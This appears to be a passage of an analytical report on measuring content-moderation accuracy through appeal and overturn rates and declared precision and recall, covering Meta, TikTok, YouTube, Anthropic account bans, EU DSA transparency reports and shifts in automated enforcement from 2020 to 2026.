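The design of the appeal form can also affect the overturn rate. The Commission has made a preliminary finding that Meta's appeal process makes it difficult for EU users to explain their disagreement or supply evidence, according to *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May. Meta denies breaking the law and says it has already changed its appeal tools. If the Commission is right, Meta's overturn rate is probably lower than it would otherwise be, because some users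 lose appeals that an explanation would have won. The remaining reversals would then be better evidence about the software, because the reviewer and the classifier would have judged the same material.

Platforms also differ in how they treat doubtful cases. Two platforms could receive identical appeals, of which 30 per cent concern obvious mistakes, 30 per cent concern borderline posts and the rest concern clear violations. A platform that gives users the benefit of the doubt would reverse 60 per cent of the appealed decisions, while one that restores only the obvious mistakes would reverse 30 per cent. No platform in the tabulation discloses how sure a reviewer must be before restoring a post, so outsiders cannot adjust reversal rates for this difference.

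The gap between TikTok and YouTube is therefore hard to interpret. TikTok's overturn odds are about 0.86 (46.2 to 53.8), roughly eight times YouTube's 0.11. If reviewers on both services were always right, TikTok's software could be making far more mistakes. But the two services could equally have identical error rates if wronged users' likelihood of appealing, relative to that of correctly moderated users, were eight times as high on TikTok as on YouTube. Such a large difference is conceivable. YouTube receives more complaints per decision than the other services, and it suspended people for "manifestly unfounded complaints" 1.5 million times in the same six months, so it may attract many hopeless appeals.

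### Breakdowns by policy, language and automation

A platform-wide overturn rate can hide a serious failure in one type of content. Suppose that 1 per cent of TikTok's complaints concerned posts in a dialect its software handled badly, and that reviewers reversed the decision in 80 per cent of those cases and 46 per cent of the rest. The overall rate would be 46.3 per cent, only a third of a percentage point higher than without the dialect posts, even though those posts accounted for more than 120,000 reversals in half a year.

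The harmonised reports give more detail about decisions than about complaints. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) notes that readers can now compare how many decisions platforms make in areas such as cyber violence, the protection of minors and scams. Platforms also report what share of their own-initiative decisions software made alone. The complaint tables have no breakdown by content area, automation or language. Readers can therefore see how many posts a platform removed as scams and how many complaints it granted in total, but not how many of the scam removals it reversed.

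Platforms presumably have the missing numbers. TikTok (2025) wrote that "appeal success rates stayed broadly stable across policies" in the first half of 2025, which it could only know by calculating those rates. This is some evidence that no policy area suddenly got worse. But a stable rate can still be high, and a problem in one language would not show up if the other languages outweighed it.

The failure to separate automated removals from human ones in reinstatement figures is just as limiting. TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, 152.6 million of them by automation, and reinstated 8.4 million, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Most of the reinstated videos were probably automated removals, because most removals were automated. But the other 22.7 million removals could account for every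 reinstatement. If we ignore reinstatements of videos removed in earlier quarters, TikTok could have reversed anywhere from zero to 5.5 per cent of its automated removals. A separate count of reinstatements for automated removals would give the actual share.

### Copyright disputes on YouTube

Since 2021, YouTube has published separate figures on copyright, which cover far more automated decisions than the EU complaint data. Its Content ID system compares uploaded videos with reference files that music labels, film studios and other rightsholders supply. When it finds a match, it makes a claim on the rightsholder's behalf, which can block the video or direct its advertising revenue to the rightsholder.

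YouTube's Content ID made 2.5 billion claims in 2025, 14 per cent more than in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of them, or 0.51 per cent, and won 67 per cent of those disputes, overturning about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35 per cent of the total. When a rightsholder rejected a dispute and the uploader appealed, the uploader won 75 per cent of the time.

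These win rates are higher than those of the large social platforms, but a win means something different here because the rightsholder who benefits from the claim decides the dispute, not YouTube. The rightsholder can uphold the claim, release it or do nothing. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that a claim expires after 30 days without a response and that an expired claim counts as a win for the uploader. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* attributes uploaders' wins in late 2023 to claimants who released their claims or missed the deadline, without separating the two. Some wins will involve valid claims that rightsholders let expire because the video had too few views to be worth the effort.

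An uploader can deserve to win a dispute even when the software matched the right recording. The uploader may have a licence, or the claimant may have registered music that it does not own. The mistake is then in the rights information attached to the match. Content ID disputes are therefore weak evidence of misgeneralization.

The low dispute rate is also a poor measure of accuracy. Uploaders contested 9.9 per cent of removals that rightsholders requested through YouTube's public web form, almost 20 times the rate for Content ID. Requests through the form lead YouTube to take the video down, whereas in more than 90 per cent of Content ID claims the rightsholder chooses to collect advertising revenue, so the uploader usually has less to lose by accepting the claim. Some uploaders may also be afraid to dispute claims. After YouTube's first copyright report, the digital rights group EFF argued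 that uploaders' high success rate did not show that the dispute process worked, because many creators were too afraid of losing their channels to use it.

The copyright series has two features that the EU complaint tables lack. First, it follows a fixed set of claims. For the second half of 2023, Google counted disputes against the claims made in those six months, up to a date about three months after the period ended. This avoids dividing one period's disputes by another period's claims, though it misses any disputes that came later. Second, YouTube separates automated claims from manual ones. In 2024, uploaders disputed 1.13 per cent of manual claims and 0.54 per cent of automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Rightsholders have most reason to make a claim by hand when the software has found no match, so manual claims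 may involve harder cases, such as short clips and altered recordings. The dispute rates therefore don't show that the software is twice as accurate as people.

### Account bans at Anthropic

AI developers also use automated detection to enforce their rules, and they ban accounts where a social network might only delete a post. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes half-yearly counts of bans, appeals and overturned bans. The latest counts are in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), last updated in July. Earlier counts come from *Platform Security* (2025) and the August 2025 and January 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*. The appeal figures for the second half of 2025 come from No AI Lockout, a campaign against account lockouts, which copied them from Anthropic's site.

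| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturned per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

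In the first half of 2026, the number of bans rose almost eightfold from the previous half-year, and the number of overturned bans rose about 25-fold. The appeal rate barely changed, but the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled, and the odds of success rose by a factor of 3.5. If reviewers were equally reliable in both periods, and wronged users' tendency to appeal relative to other users did not change, the odds that a ban was wrongful also rose by a factor of about 3.5.

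That is a reason to suspect that detection became less precise as it expanded, as one would expect if Anthropic had lowered a threshold or applied a classifier to new kinds of accounts. Anthropic may instead have reviewed appeals more generously, or worked through a backlog from 2025, since its figures do not link an overturned ban to the period in which the ban occurred. The mix of bans may also have changed. The company's August 2025 page described enforcement of its usage policy alone, while the two later editions also cover its terms of service and its list of supported countries. A ban for connecting from an unsupported country is a different kind of decision from a ban for trying to build malware, and a traveller could get it overturned with a simple explanation. The wider description was already in place in January 2026, so the change in wording alone cannot explain the jump that followed,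 but a surge in location bans could.

Even after the increase, about one in ten appeals to Anthropic succeeded, compared with roughly one in three at Facebook and Instagram. The gap may partly reflect what users are appealing. Anthropic's figures cover account bans, while the social platforms' figures also cover deleted posts, and people who lose an account may appeal even when they have little chance of success. Anthropic does not break down its appeals by rule, user language or detection method, so mistaken bans from a safety classifier that confused biology coursework with weapons research would be counted together with those from a faulty location check.

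## Appeal outcomes compared with platforms' own accuracy estimates

Unlike appeals, a random sample of removals includes mistakes that nobody contested. Meta published worldwide precision figures based on samples for the first time in December 2025. The first harmonised EU reports, from February 2026, also contain self-reported accuracy figures from the largest platforms. Some of these figures are hard to reconcile with the same companies' appeal records.

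### How Meta counts its wrongful removals

Meta's precision figure covers mistakes by both software and human reviewers. Meta says the samples include posts in several languages and the estimate covers most but not all enforcement of its Community Standards.

Meta also estimates the number of wrongful removals, which it calls false positive volume. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company multiplies the error rate for each type of violation by the number of removals of that type, then adds up the results, because volumes differ greatly between types. If Facebook removed 300 million posts as spam with 98 per cent precision, and 8 million posts for violence and incitement with 60 per cent precision, there would be 6 million wrongful spam removals and 3.2 million wrongful violence removals. If Meta applied the spam precision to both, it would estimate only 160,000 wrongful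 violence removals.

When a category has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of the next larger group. This should distort the worldwide total very little, but it could hide a classifier's failure in one small language, because Meta would assign that language the average error rate of a larger group. The failure would also barely change overall precision or a platform-wide overturn rate.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90 per cent on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram, which means about one removal in ten was a mistake. Since Meta removed less than 1 per cent of what people posted, wrongful removals affected fewer than one post in a thousand. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put precision at around 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026.

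Meta's summary of the 2025 quarter gives percentages but no counts of wrongful removals. In *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, an article for the news site The Post Millennial, Nightingale takes the counts from Meta's enforcement report. Meta wrongly removed more than 36.5 million items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 52.7 million in three months. These counts fit the error rates of 10 and 13 per cent, which imply about 365 million total removals on Facebook and 125 million on Instagram.

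The same summary gives no total for restored content that we could divide by the 52.7 million. The policy pages of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* list restored content separately for each type of violation. Even a total would be a poor match, because Meta counts posts restored after an appeal, after the company found its own mistake, or after circumstances changed, and in the last case the removal may have been correct. Some posts restored in one quarter were removed in an earlier one.

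All these estimates depend on the people who label the samples. Meta reported that nudity became more prevalent on both services in the third quarter of 2025, but attributed this largely to changes in reviewer training and workflow that affected how it labelled the samples. A precision estimate could shift for the same reason. In March 2026, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* announced that the company was starting to use AI to measure the prevalence of rule-breaking content. If Meta did the same for precision, the labelling model could make the same mistakes as the model that removed the posts. Wei and colleagues argue that human labels are necessary because relying on classifiers alone biases the result.

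### What eight platforms declared in the EU

Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall accuracy, precision and recall that eight social media platforms reported for their automated moderation in the second half of 2025. The last column of this table is calculated from those three figures.

| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
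| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | 145% (impossible) |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

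If a platform measures all three on the same set of items, they constrain one another. Write A for accuracy, P for precision and R for recall. For every correct removal, there are (1 − P)/P wrongful removals and (1 − R)/R missed violations, and these errors must add up to a share 1 − A of all the items. Therefore:

share that broke the rules = (1 − A)(1/R) / [(1 − P)/P + (1 − R)/R]

The results suggest that the platforms tested their software on very different kinds of content. About 96 per cent of the items behind TikTok's figures broke the rules. They cannot be typical uploads, since TikTok removes only about 0.7 per cent of uploaded videos, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. TikTok may have tested its software mainly on posts that had already been flagged, in which case its recall of 93.8 per cent would leave out violations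 that were never flagged.

YouTube's recall of 0.0015, far below the other platforms', means that its software removed about one in 670 of the rule-breaking items in the test. Only about 1 per cent of YouTube's test items broke the rules, which is closer to what a sample of everything on the site might contain. YouTube may also have counted a video as missed if its software flagged it and a person then removed it, since the templates ask about content that software removes automatically. Either the sampling or this way of counting would make YouTube's recall much lower than TikTok's even if their classifiers were equally good.

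Snapchat reported 94 per cent precision, 95 per cent recall and 84 per cent accuracy. These figures cannot all describe the same set of items, because that precision and recall would put accuracy at about 90 per cent or higher. Averaging across countries or moderation systems could produce this combination.

The accuracy column is the least informative. Facebook's software missed 48 per cent of rule-breaking content, yet its declared accuracy was 100 per cent. Wei and colleagues demonstrate the problem using a deliberately crude filter that deletes any comment containing one of ten words. They ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which about 100,000 were toxic. The filter was nearly 95 per cent accurate, even though it found only a third of the toxic comments and 42 per cent of the comments it deleted were harmless.

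### How declared errors compare with reversals

Combining each platform's declared precision with the numbers of decisions and reversals in its EU report gives a rough estimate of the share of mistakes that appeals correct.

| Service, July to December 2025 | Implied mistakes per 100 decisions | Reversals per 100 decisions | Reversals as a share of implied mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 2.4 | 2.8 | 115% |
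| Facebook and Instagram | 3.8 | 2.4 | 64% |
| YouTube, including ads | 7.5 | 0.9 | 12% |
| Snapchat | 6.0 | 0.08 | 1% |

YouTube declared about three times as many mistakes per decision as TikTok but reversed only a third as many decisions. For user content alone, its declared error rate was more than five times TikTok's. Ranking the two services by reversals would therefore make YouTube's software look more accurate, even though TikTok declared higher precision.

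Differences in appeal behaviour could explain the contradiction only if they were very large. If reviewers on both services were always right, TikTok's figures would mean that wrongly moderated users were about 35 times as likely to appeal as correctly moderated ones, while YouTube's would mean that the two groups were about equally likely to appeal. More plausibly, the services differ in several ways, including how readily each company grants an appeal and how it measured precision.

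TikTok's 115 per cent suggests that the figures do not match, since corrected mistakes cannot outnumber all mistakes. The excess would disappear if about 13 per cent of the reversals were something else, such as corrections of older decisions or removals of reported posts that TikTok had left up. The worldwide gap is larger. TikTok removed 204.5 million videos in the third quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.95 million, or 4.4 per cent, according to Lanka Business Online. If its worldwide error rate were 2.4 per cent, at least 45 per cent of those reinstatements could not be corrections of mistakes made that quarter. TikTok declared its precision only for the EU, so it may have a higher error rate elsewhere.

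For Facebook and Instagram, the share of mistakes reversed depends on which of Meta's estimates is used. At the declared EU precision, the two services made about 8.6 million mistakes in the EU in six months, and their 5.5 million reversals amount to 64 per cent of that total. At Meta's worldwide error rates of up to 10 and 13 per cent, they made up to 24 million mistakes, and the same reversals amount to about 23 per cent of that maximum.

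Both percentages depend on the large assumption that all Meta's decisions have the same error rate as its content removals. According to Trujillo and colleagues, more than three quarters of Meta's entries in the EU database concern accounts, and Meta may be much better or worse at spotting fake accounts than at judging posts. In all four rows of the table, the declared precision covers only automated removals, while the decisions include decisions made by people and milder measures such as demotion. The estimates also leave out mistakes that a platform corrected without a complaint.

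### Why Meta's EU precision is higher than its worldwide precision

For late 2025, Meta declared EU precision of 96 per cent on Facebook and 97 per cent on Instagram, compared with worldwide figures of more than 90 and 87 per cent. Part of the gap probably comes from human decisions, which the worldwide estimate includes. Meta sends uncertain cases to reviewers, so their removals are likely to include more mistakes.

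This is unlikely to explain the whole gap on Facebook. In the first half of 2025, software made 19.3 million of Facebook's 23.8 million removals of unpaid posts in the EU, or 81 per cent, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). If the worldwide split were the same, and software were right 96 per cent of the time, reviewers would have to be wrong in 36 per cent of their removals to bring overall accuracy down to 90 per cent.

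The mix of violations may also affect precision. Spam made up 56 per cent of Facebook's automated removals of unpaid posts in the EU in that half-year, and spam is often repetitive enough for software to recognise easily. Bullying made up only 1 per cent, or 199,000 removals, because reviewers made most of the bullying removals. If software had got all 199,000 wrong, Facebook's automated precision would have been about one percentage point lower. A region with less spam, or with more automated removals under rules that depend on context, could have much lower precision with the same software.

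Of the possible explanations for the gap between 90 and 96 per cent, language is the most relevant to misgeneralization. Meta's worldwide figure includes many languages from outside the EU, and its classifiers probably had less training data in some of them. If so, part of the gap would reflect the software's poorer performance on content unlike its training data. Testing this would require worldwide precision figures for each language, with automated and human decisions separated and the mix of violations held constant. Meta reports figures for all 24 official EU languages, but the problem is likely to be worst in languages outside that group.

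The reporting periods also differ, but timing is a less likely explanation. The EU reports cover the last quarter of 2025, when a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals, while the worldwide estimate is for the third quarter. If the bug affected users in the EU, it would have lowered the EU figure.

### Accuracy figures that complaints cannot test

The EU templates do not specify how a platform should determine which decisions were correct. Agarwal and colleagues identify three approaches the text allows. A platform can relabel a random sample, which is expensive and must be repeated for every report. It can describe the quality of its software in words, which leaves nothing to test. Or it can treat every decision that survives the complaint process as correct, which costs almost nothing because the records already exist.

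Suppose a platform that uses the third approach removes one million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals. It can declare an accuracy of 95.3 per cent. If its reviewers become stricter and reverse only 20,000, its declared accuracy rises to 98 per cent, although it removed the same posts. Hiding the appeal button would also raise the figure. Reversals cannot be used to check this figure, because it is 100 per cent minus the reversal rate.

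The declared figures alone are not enough to tell whether a platform estimated its precision from complaints or by relabeling samples. Subtracting TikTok's 2.8 reversals per 100 decisions from 100 gives 97.2, close to its declared precision of 97.6. But the same calculation gives 97.6 for both Facebook and Instagram, which is also close to their declared 96 and 97, even though Meta's published method is to relabel samples. A close match is therefore only weak evidence that a platform used complaints. For YouTube, the calculation gives 99.1, far above its declared precision for user content, so YouTube probably didn't derive that figure from complaints. The best place to check is the description of its method that each platform has to publish with its figures.

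### What researchers want platforms to publish

In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy distinguishes operational metrics, such as counts of removals and appeals, from evaluation metrics, which require someone to judge whether the decisions were right. Davy argues that the DSA mostly requires operational metrics. In late 2024, Meta's quarterly removals for adult nudity roughly doubled to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that wrongful removals rose, but without a precision estimate, nobody outside Meta could say by how much.

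Davy recounts that as early as 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook urged it to publish precision and recall, and warned against using reversal rates as the only public measure of accuracy. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such metrics, although it was already using them internally. The December 2025 figures partly address Davy's criticism that Meta still does not publish precision. Davy also dismisses the accuracy indicators published under the DSA as essentially meaningless. That is largely true of the recall figures in the first harmonised reports, but too harsh for Meta's precision figures, because the company has publicly explained how it samples and labels.

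Estimating recall requires labelling more posts than estimating precision, because violations are rare among the posts that stayed up. A platform needs to label about 3,500 removals to estimate a precision of 90 per cent to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence. If one remaining post in 1,000 breaks the rules, the platform needs to label about 96,000 remaining posts to estimate that rate to within a fifth of its true value.

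Wei and colleagues propose a method that requires less labelling. A classifier first sorts the remaining posts into groups by how likely they are to break the rules. People then label a random sample from each group, and the platform weights the results by group size. In a simulation on the news-site comments, the best version needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but does not bias the estimate, because people still judge the sampled posts. Wei and colleagues also want the law to specify what counts as a correct decision. A platform could judge posts against its own rules or against national law, and the two standards would give different recall figures for the same software.

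Even good metrics are of limited use if nobody can tell which decisions they cover. Sekwenz and colleagues compared Instagram's transparency reports with its entries in the EU database and its risk assessment. As Agarwal and colleagues describe it, the Sekwenz framework treats a discrepancy as a reason to investigate how the platform compiled its data, not as a measure of wrong decisions.

In one of many such discrepancies, YouTube reported 30 million decisions on user content made on its own initiative under its terms and conditions, but its database entries show only 170,000. X reported 20.9 million such decisions, but the database contains none. X labelled nearly all its 218,000 other entries as synthetic media, and recorded practically all of them as decided without automation on the day of posting, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. They rated X's database entries 1 out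 of 5 for quality and its transparency report 4.67, and suspect that separate teams prepare the two. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), an audit of moderation during an election, cites earlier research that found platforms formally complied with the database's requirements but left out many optional details that would have made the entries informative.

Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software check every report against the templates before publication. A check on whether accuracy, precision and recall are mathematically compatible would have flagged Snapchat's figures. The researchers also want clearer definitions of fully and partly automated decisions, since platforms apply these terms differently.

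Agarwal and colleagues want platforms to commit in advance to precision and recall targets set independently of the complaint record. They acknowledge that a platform could choose an easy target to protect itself, and suggest requiring it to publish the target it uses internally and explain any change. Because separate targets for every policy, language and product would be a heavy burden, they would require targets only where there are enough decisions to test them. This would exempt many small languages and new products, where content is most likely to differ from a classifier's training data. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the ceiling on recall calculated from user reports could partly fill this gap, because it is valid however few people report.

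## What happened to appeals when automation suddenly changed

Comparing one platform before and after a sudden change avoids some of the problems of comparing two platforms, because the users, the rules and the appeal form mostly stay the same. Reversals per removal change in proportion to the error rate if the share of wronged users who appeal (w) stays constant. The overturn odds track the odds of a wrongful removal if wronged users' tendency to appeal relative to other users (w/r) stays constant. When both measures move strongly in the same direction, accuracy probably changed.

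### YouTube in spring 2020

In March 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic forced platforms to send most of their moderators home. Until then, YouTube's software had flagged suspicious videos for human reviewers, who cleared millions of them every quarter. With far fewer reviewers, the company could either remove only what its remaining staff could check or let the software remove videos on its own. It chose the latter, knowing that the software would also remove some videos that broke no rules, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020).

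The table's removal figures come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, its appeal figures from MyJoyOnline (2020), and its second-quarter reinstatements from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The first-quarter reinstatements are calculated from YouTube's overturn rate.

| YouTube videos | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
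|---|---|---|
| Removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Appeals per 100 removals | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Reinstated on appeal | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Overturn rate | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstatements per 100 removals | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Reinstatements per removal doubled, and the odds that an appeal succeeded tripled, from 1:3 to 1:1. If 5 per cent of removals were wrongful before the change, doubling that rate gives about 10 per cent afterwards, and tripling the odds gives about 14 per cent. The additional removals look much more error-prone than the earlier ones. If the first quarter's appeals had recurred with the same outcomes after the change, the additional 159,000 appeals would account for about 120,000 reinstatements, a success rate of 75 per cent.

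YouTube stopped issuing strikes, which can eventually lead to the loss of a channel, for most videos that software removed without human review. This could have affected who appealed. People whose videos did break the rules had less reason to appeal, and unsuccessful appeals fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 100 removals. The tripling of the odds that an appeal succeeded would therefore overstate the increase in errors. But users whose videos were wrongly removed also had less at stake, so the doubling of reinstatements would understate it.

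The pandemic may have made moderation harder in other ways. Michigan Public (2020) reported that the amount of content to review was rising sharply as platforms acted against misinformation about the virus. Posts about a new disease also differed from the data used to train existing classifiers. Still, YouTube had warned in March that creators might see more removals, and the predicted errors did occur. The first quarter also includes about two weeks after the change, so the true difference between the quarters was probably a little larger.

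The classifiers may have been making the same mistakes for years, with reviewers catching them before anything was removed. YouTube also deliberately accepted lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. The 2020 figures are good evidence that human reviewers had been catching a lot of software errors, but they don't show how many of the errors came from misgeneralization and how many from a lower threshold for removal.

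YouTube later decided to restore some human review. Its product chief, Neal Mohan, told the *Financial Times* that software was good at removing clearly harmful videos but did poorly on borderline ones, according to *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重*, an article by 何 for a Taiwanese fact-checking organisation.

### Facebook and Instagram in spring 2020

Facebook also sent its reviewers home in March. YouTube put extra staff on appeals, but Facebook often stopped offering them. Users could still register disagreement, and Facebook reviewed many of these responses and restored some posts, according to its vice president of integrity in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020). It did not count these responses as appeals. In the first quarter, users appealed 2.3 million nudity removals, according to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020). In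 the second quarter, appeals fell to nearly zero in every category, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020).

EFF compared removals and restorations for the two quarters.

| Service and policy | Removed, first quarter | Restored, first quarter | Removed, second quarter | Restored, second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, terrorism | 440,000 | 690 | 380,000 | 70 |
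| Instagram, child nudity and exploitation | 1 million | 16,200 | 479,000 | 10 |
| Facebook, terrorism | 6.3 million | 199,200 | 8.7 million | 533,000 |

Instagram's restorations of posts removed for child nudity fell sharply when the company lost most of its reviewers. Users' loss of their usual way to get a post back explains this far better than an improvement in accuracy, which would have had to be about 800-fold. Facebook later corrected Instagram's restoration counts because it had left out some comments and had a problem with a data source, but Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) describes the changes as minimal in most policy areas.

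Facebook's restorations of terrorism content rose instead. The company restored all 533,000 posts without an appeal, which counts against EFF's explanation that more posts came back on Facebook because users could appeal there. Bulk corrections are a more likely reason. When Meta mistakenly removes many copies of the same post, one appeal is enough for it to restore them all, according to Meta's *Restored content* (2022). A single bad entry in a matching bank could therefore account for a large part of the increase.

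The loss of appeals mattered most where automation was expanding. Facebook's hate speech removals rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million in one quarter, which Rosen attributed to better detection in English and wider automation in languages including Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese. A classifier newly applied to Burmese was likely to misgeneralize, and users had almost no chance that quarter to show that it was wrong. The gap in the record is also long, because Meta left users' disagreements out of its appeal counts until the second quarter of 2022, when it began to include the ones it had reviewed.

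WITNESS's *As content moderators go home content could go down* (2020) reports that Facebook blamed a bug in its anti-spam software, not missing reviewers, for some of the wrongful removals that users complained about that March. Facebook said it had fixed the bug.

Missed violations probably also rose. Instagram's removals under its suicide and self-injury policy fell from 1.3 million to 275,000 when the reviewers left, then returned to 1.3 million in the third quarter, according to *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020). The company had also widened that policy by then, so not all of the recovery came from better detection. Appeals against removals could not have revealed these misses even if the process had stayed fully open.

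### Meta's nudity removals in late 2024

In the spike that Davy describes, Meta's quarterly nudity removals roughly doubled, appeals stayed level and successful appeals more than doubled. This is harder to interpret than YouTube's case because the two measures give conflicting results. Suppose removals rose from 33 million to 66 million, with one million appeals in each quarter, and successful appeals rose from 200,000 to 420,000. Only the doubling comes from Meta's data. The overturn odds would nearly triple, which suggests a steep fall in accuracy, but reversals per 100 removals would rise only from 0.61 to 0.64, which suggests almost no change.

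If accuracy stayed the same, people whose posts broke the rules must have become much less likely to appeal. That could easily have happened if many of the additional removals were pornographic spam, since someone running a thousand fake accounts is unlikely to contest each deletion. If accuracy fell steeply, users whose posts were wrongly removed must have become less likely to appeal, perhaps because the software was now removing old posts they had forgotten. Either way, Davy is right that at least some of the additional removals were wrongful.

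At least some of the extra removals were correct. The share of views that went to prohibited nudity fell on both Facebook and Instagram that quarter. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025) attributes the drop to adjustments in the company's detection technology. A lower removal threshold would explain both the extra violations caught and the extra mistakes.

Meta later estimated in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding those aimed at large spam attacks. At that rate, 7 to 13 million of the quarter's 66.6 million nudity removals would have been wrongful. But the estimate covers all policies together, and the error rate for nudity may have been much higher or lower than average.

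### Meta's retreat from automated enforcement in 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would remove less content in order to make fewer mistakes. It kept using automation to find illegal and severe violations but relied more on user reports for other violations. It switched off automated systems that erred too often, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. By the end of March, it had halved its mistakes in the United States compared with the previous quarter. The reduction later exceeded 75 per cent, measured weekly, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

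Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) points out that Meta did not explain how it calculated the first figure. It appears to be a count of mistakes, which would fall by half if a platform removed half as many posts with no gain in precision. Facebook's worldwide spam removals fell by half, from 730 million to 366 million, and its removals of hateful content fell to 3.4 million, the lowest since 2018. The digital rights group SMEX argues that the improvement is partly due to Meta looking for fewer violations.

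SMEX is probably partly right. If the US error rate had fallen by three quarters from the 10 to 20 per cent that Meta estimated for December 2024, it would have been 2.5 to 5 per cent. Worldwide, Meta's sampled precision later in 2025 still implied that about one removal in ten was wrong. Either moderation in the United States became far more accurate than elsewhere, or much of the reduction in mistakes came from removing less. Higher thresholds should have improved precision to some extent, so greater accuracy and fewer removals probably both contributed.

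Appeals and restorations fell along with removals, but that would have happened whether removals became more accurate or there were simply fewer of them. The overturn rate, the share of appeals that succeed, would be more informative. If appeal behaviour was stable, greater accuracy should lower the rate, while a drop in volume alone should leave it level. Meta doesn't publish an overturn rate in these reports, and its counts of restored posts don't correspond closely enough to its counts of appeals to calculate one.

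At the same time, Meta rewrote its hate speech policy to allow some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people that it had previously banned. Removing such a post could therefore be correct in December but a mistake in February, and leaving it up might no longer count as a missed violation.

Meta tracks missed violations by estimating prevalence, the share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. Prevalence barely changed in most categories in early 2025. Bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent of views to 0.07–0.08 per cent, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose more, as the next table shows.

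| Period | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which changed how staff labelled samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
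| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta also blamed its mistake-reduction work for an increase in the second quarter of 2025, and said it had taken measures to limit the effect. So the retreat let more violent content through, but relabelling alone may account for a large part of the threefold rise.

The company's appeal figures don't show this downside. Users can ask Meta to reconsider leaving up a post they reported, but Meta's *Appealed content* (2022) explains that the company's enforcement report excludes those requests. That omission became more serious in 2025, when Meta began to rely on user reports for less severe violations. An outsider would also need the excluded requests to calculate an upper limit on recall.

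### The late 2025 bug

The bug that more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals in the last quarter of 2025 lasted for what Meta called "a very brief period". The company did not disclose exactly how long it lasted or which policies it affected. In the previous quarter, there were an estimated 52.7 million wrongful removals, or about 570,000 a day. Doubling that rate for one day would add about 1 per cent to the quarter's total, while doubling it for a week would add four million, or nearly 8 per cent.

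An error of this kind should be easy to spot in daily data, because it starts with a software release and stops with a fix. It would be much harder to see in the EU complaint tables, which report six-month totals. It might not appear in them at all if Meta restored the posts in bulk before their owners complained. Appeals are therefore a poor guide to bugs, although engineers could still first notice a bug through a sudden burst of appeals.

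### Language models in place of reviewers in 2026

The changes of 2020 removed human reviewers and left moderation decisions to older classifiers. Meta's later shift to language models started cautiously in early 2025, when it used them to take posts that almost certainly broke no rule out of the review queue. In 2026, it began replacing reviewers with the models. That March, it announced plans to rely less on outside moderation contractors, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026).

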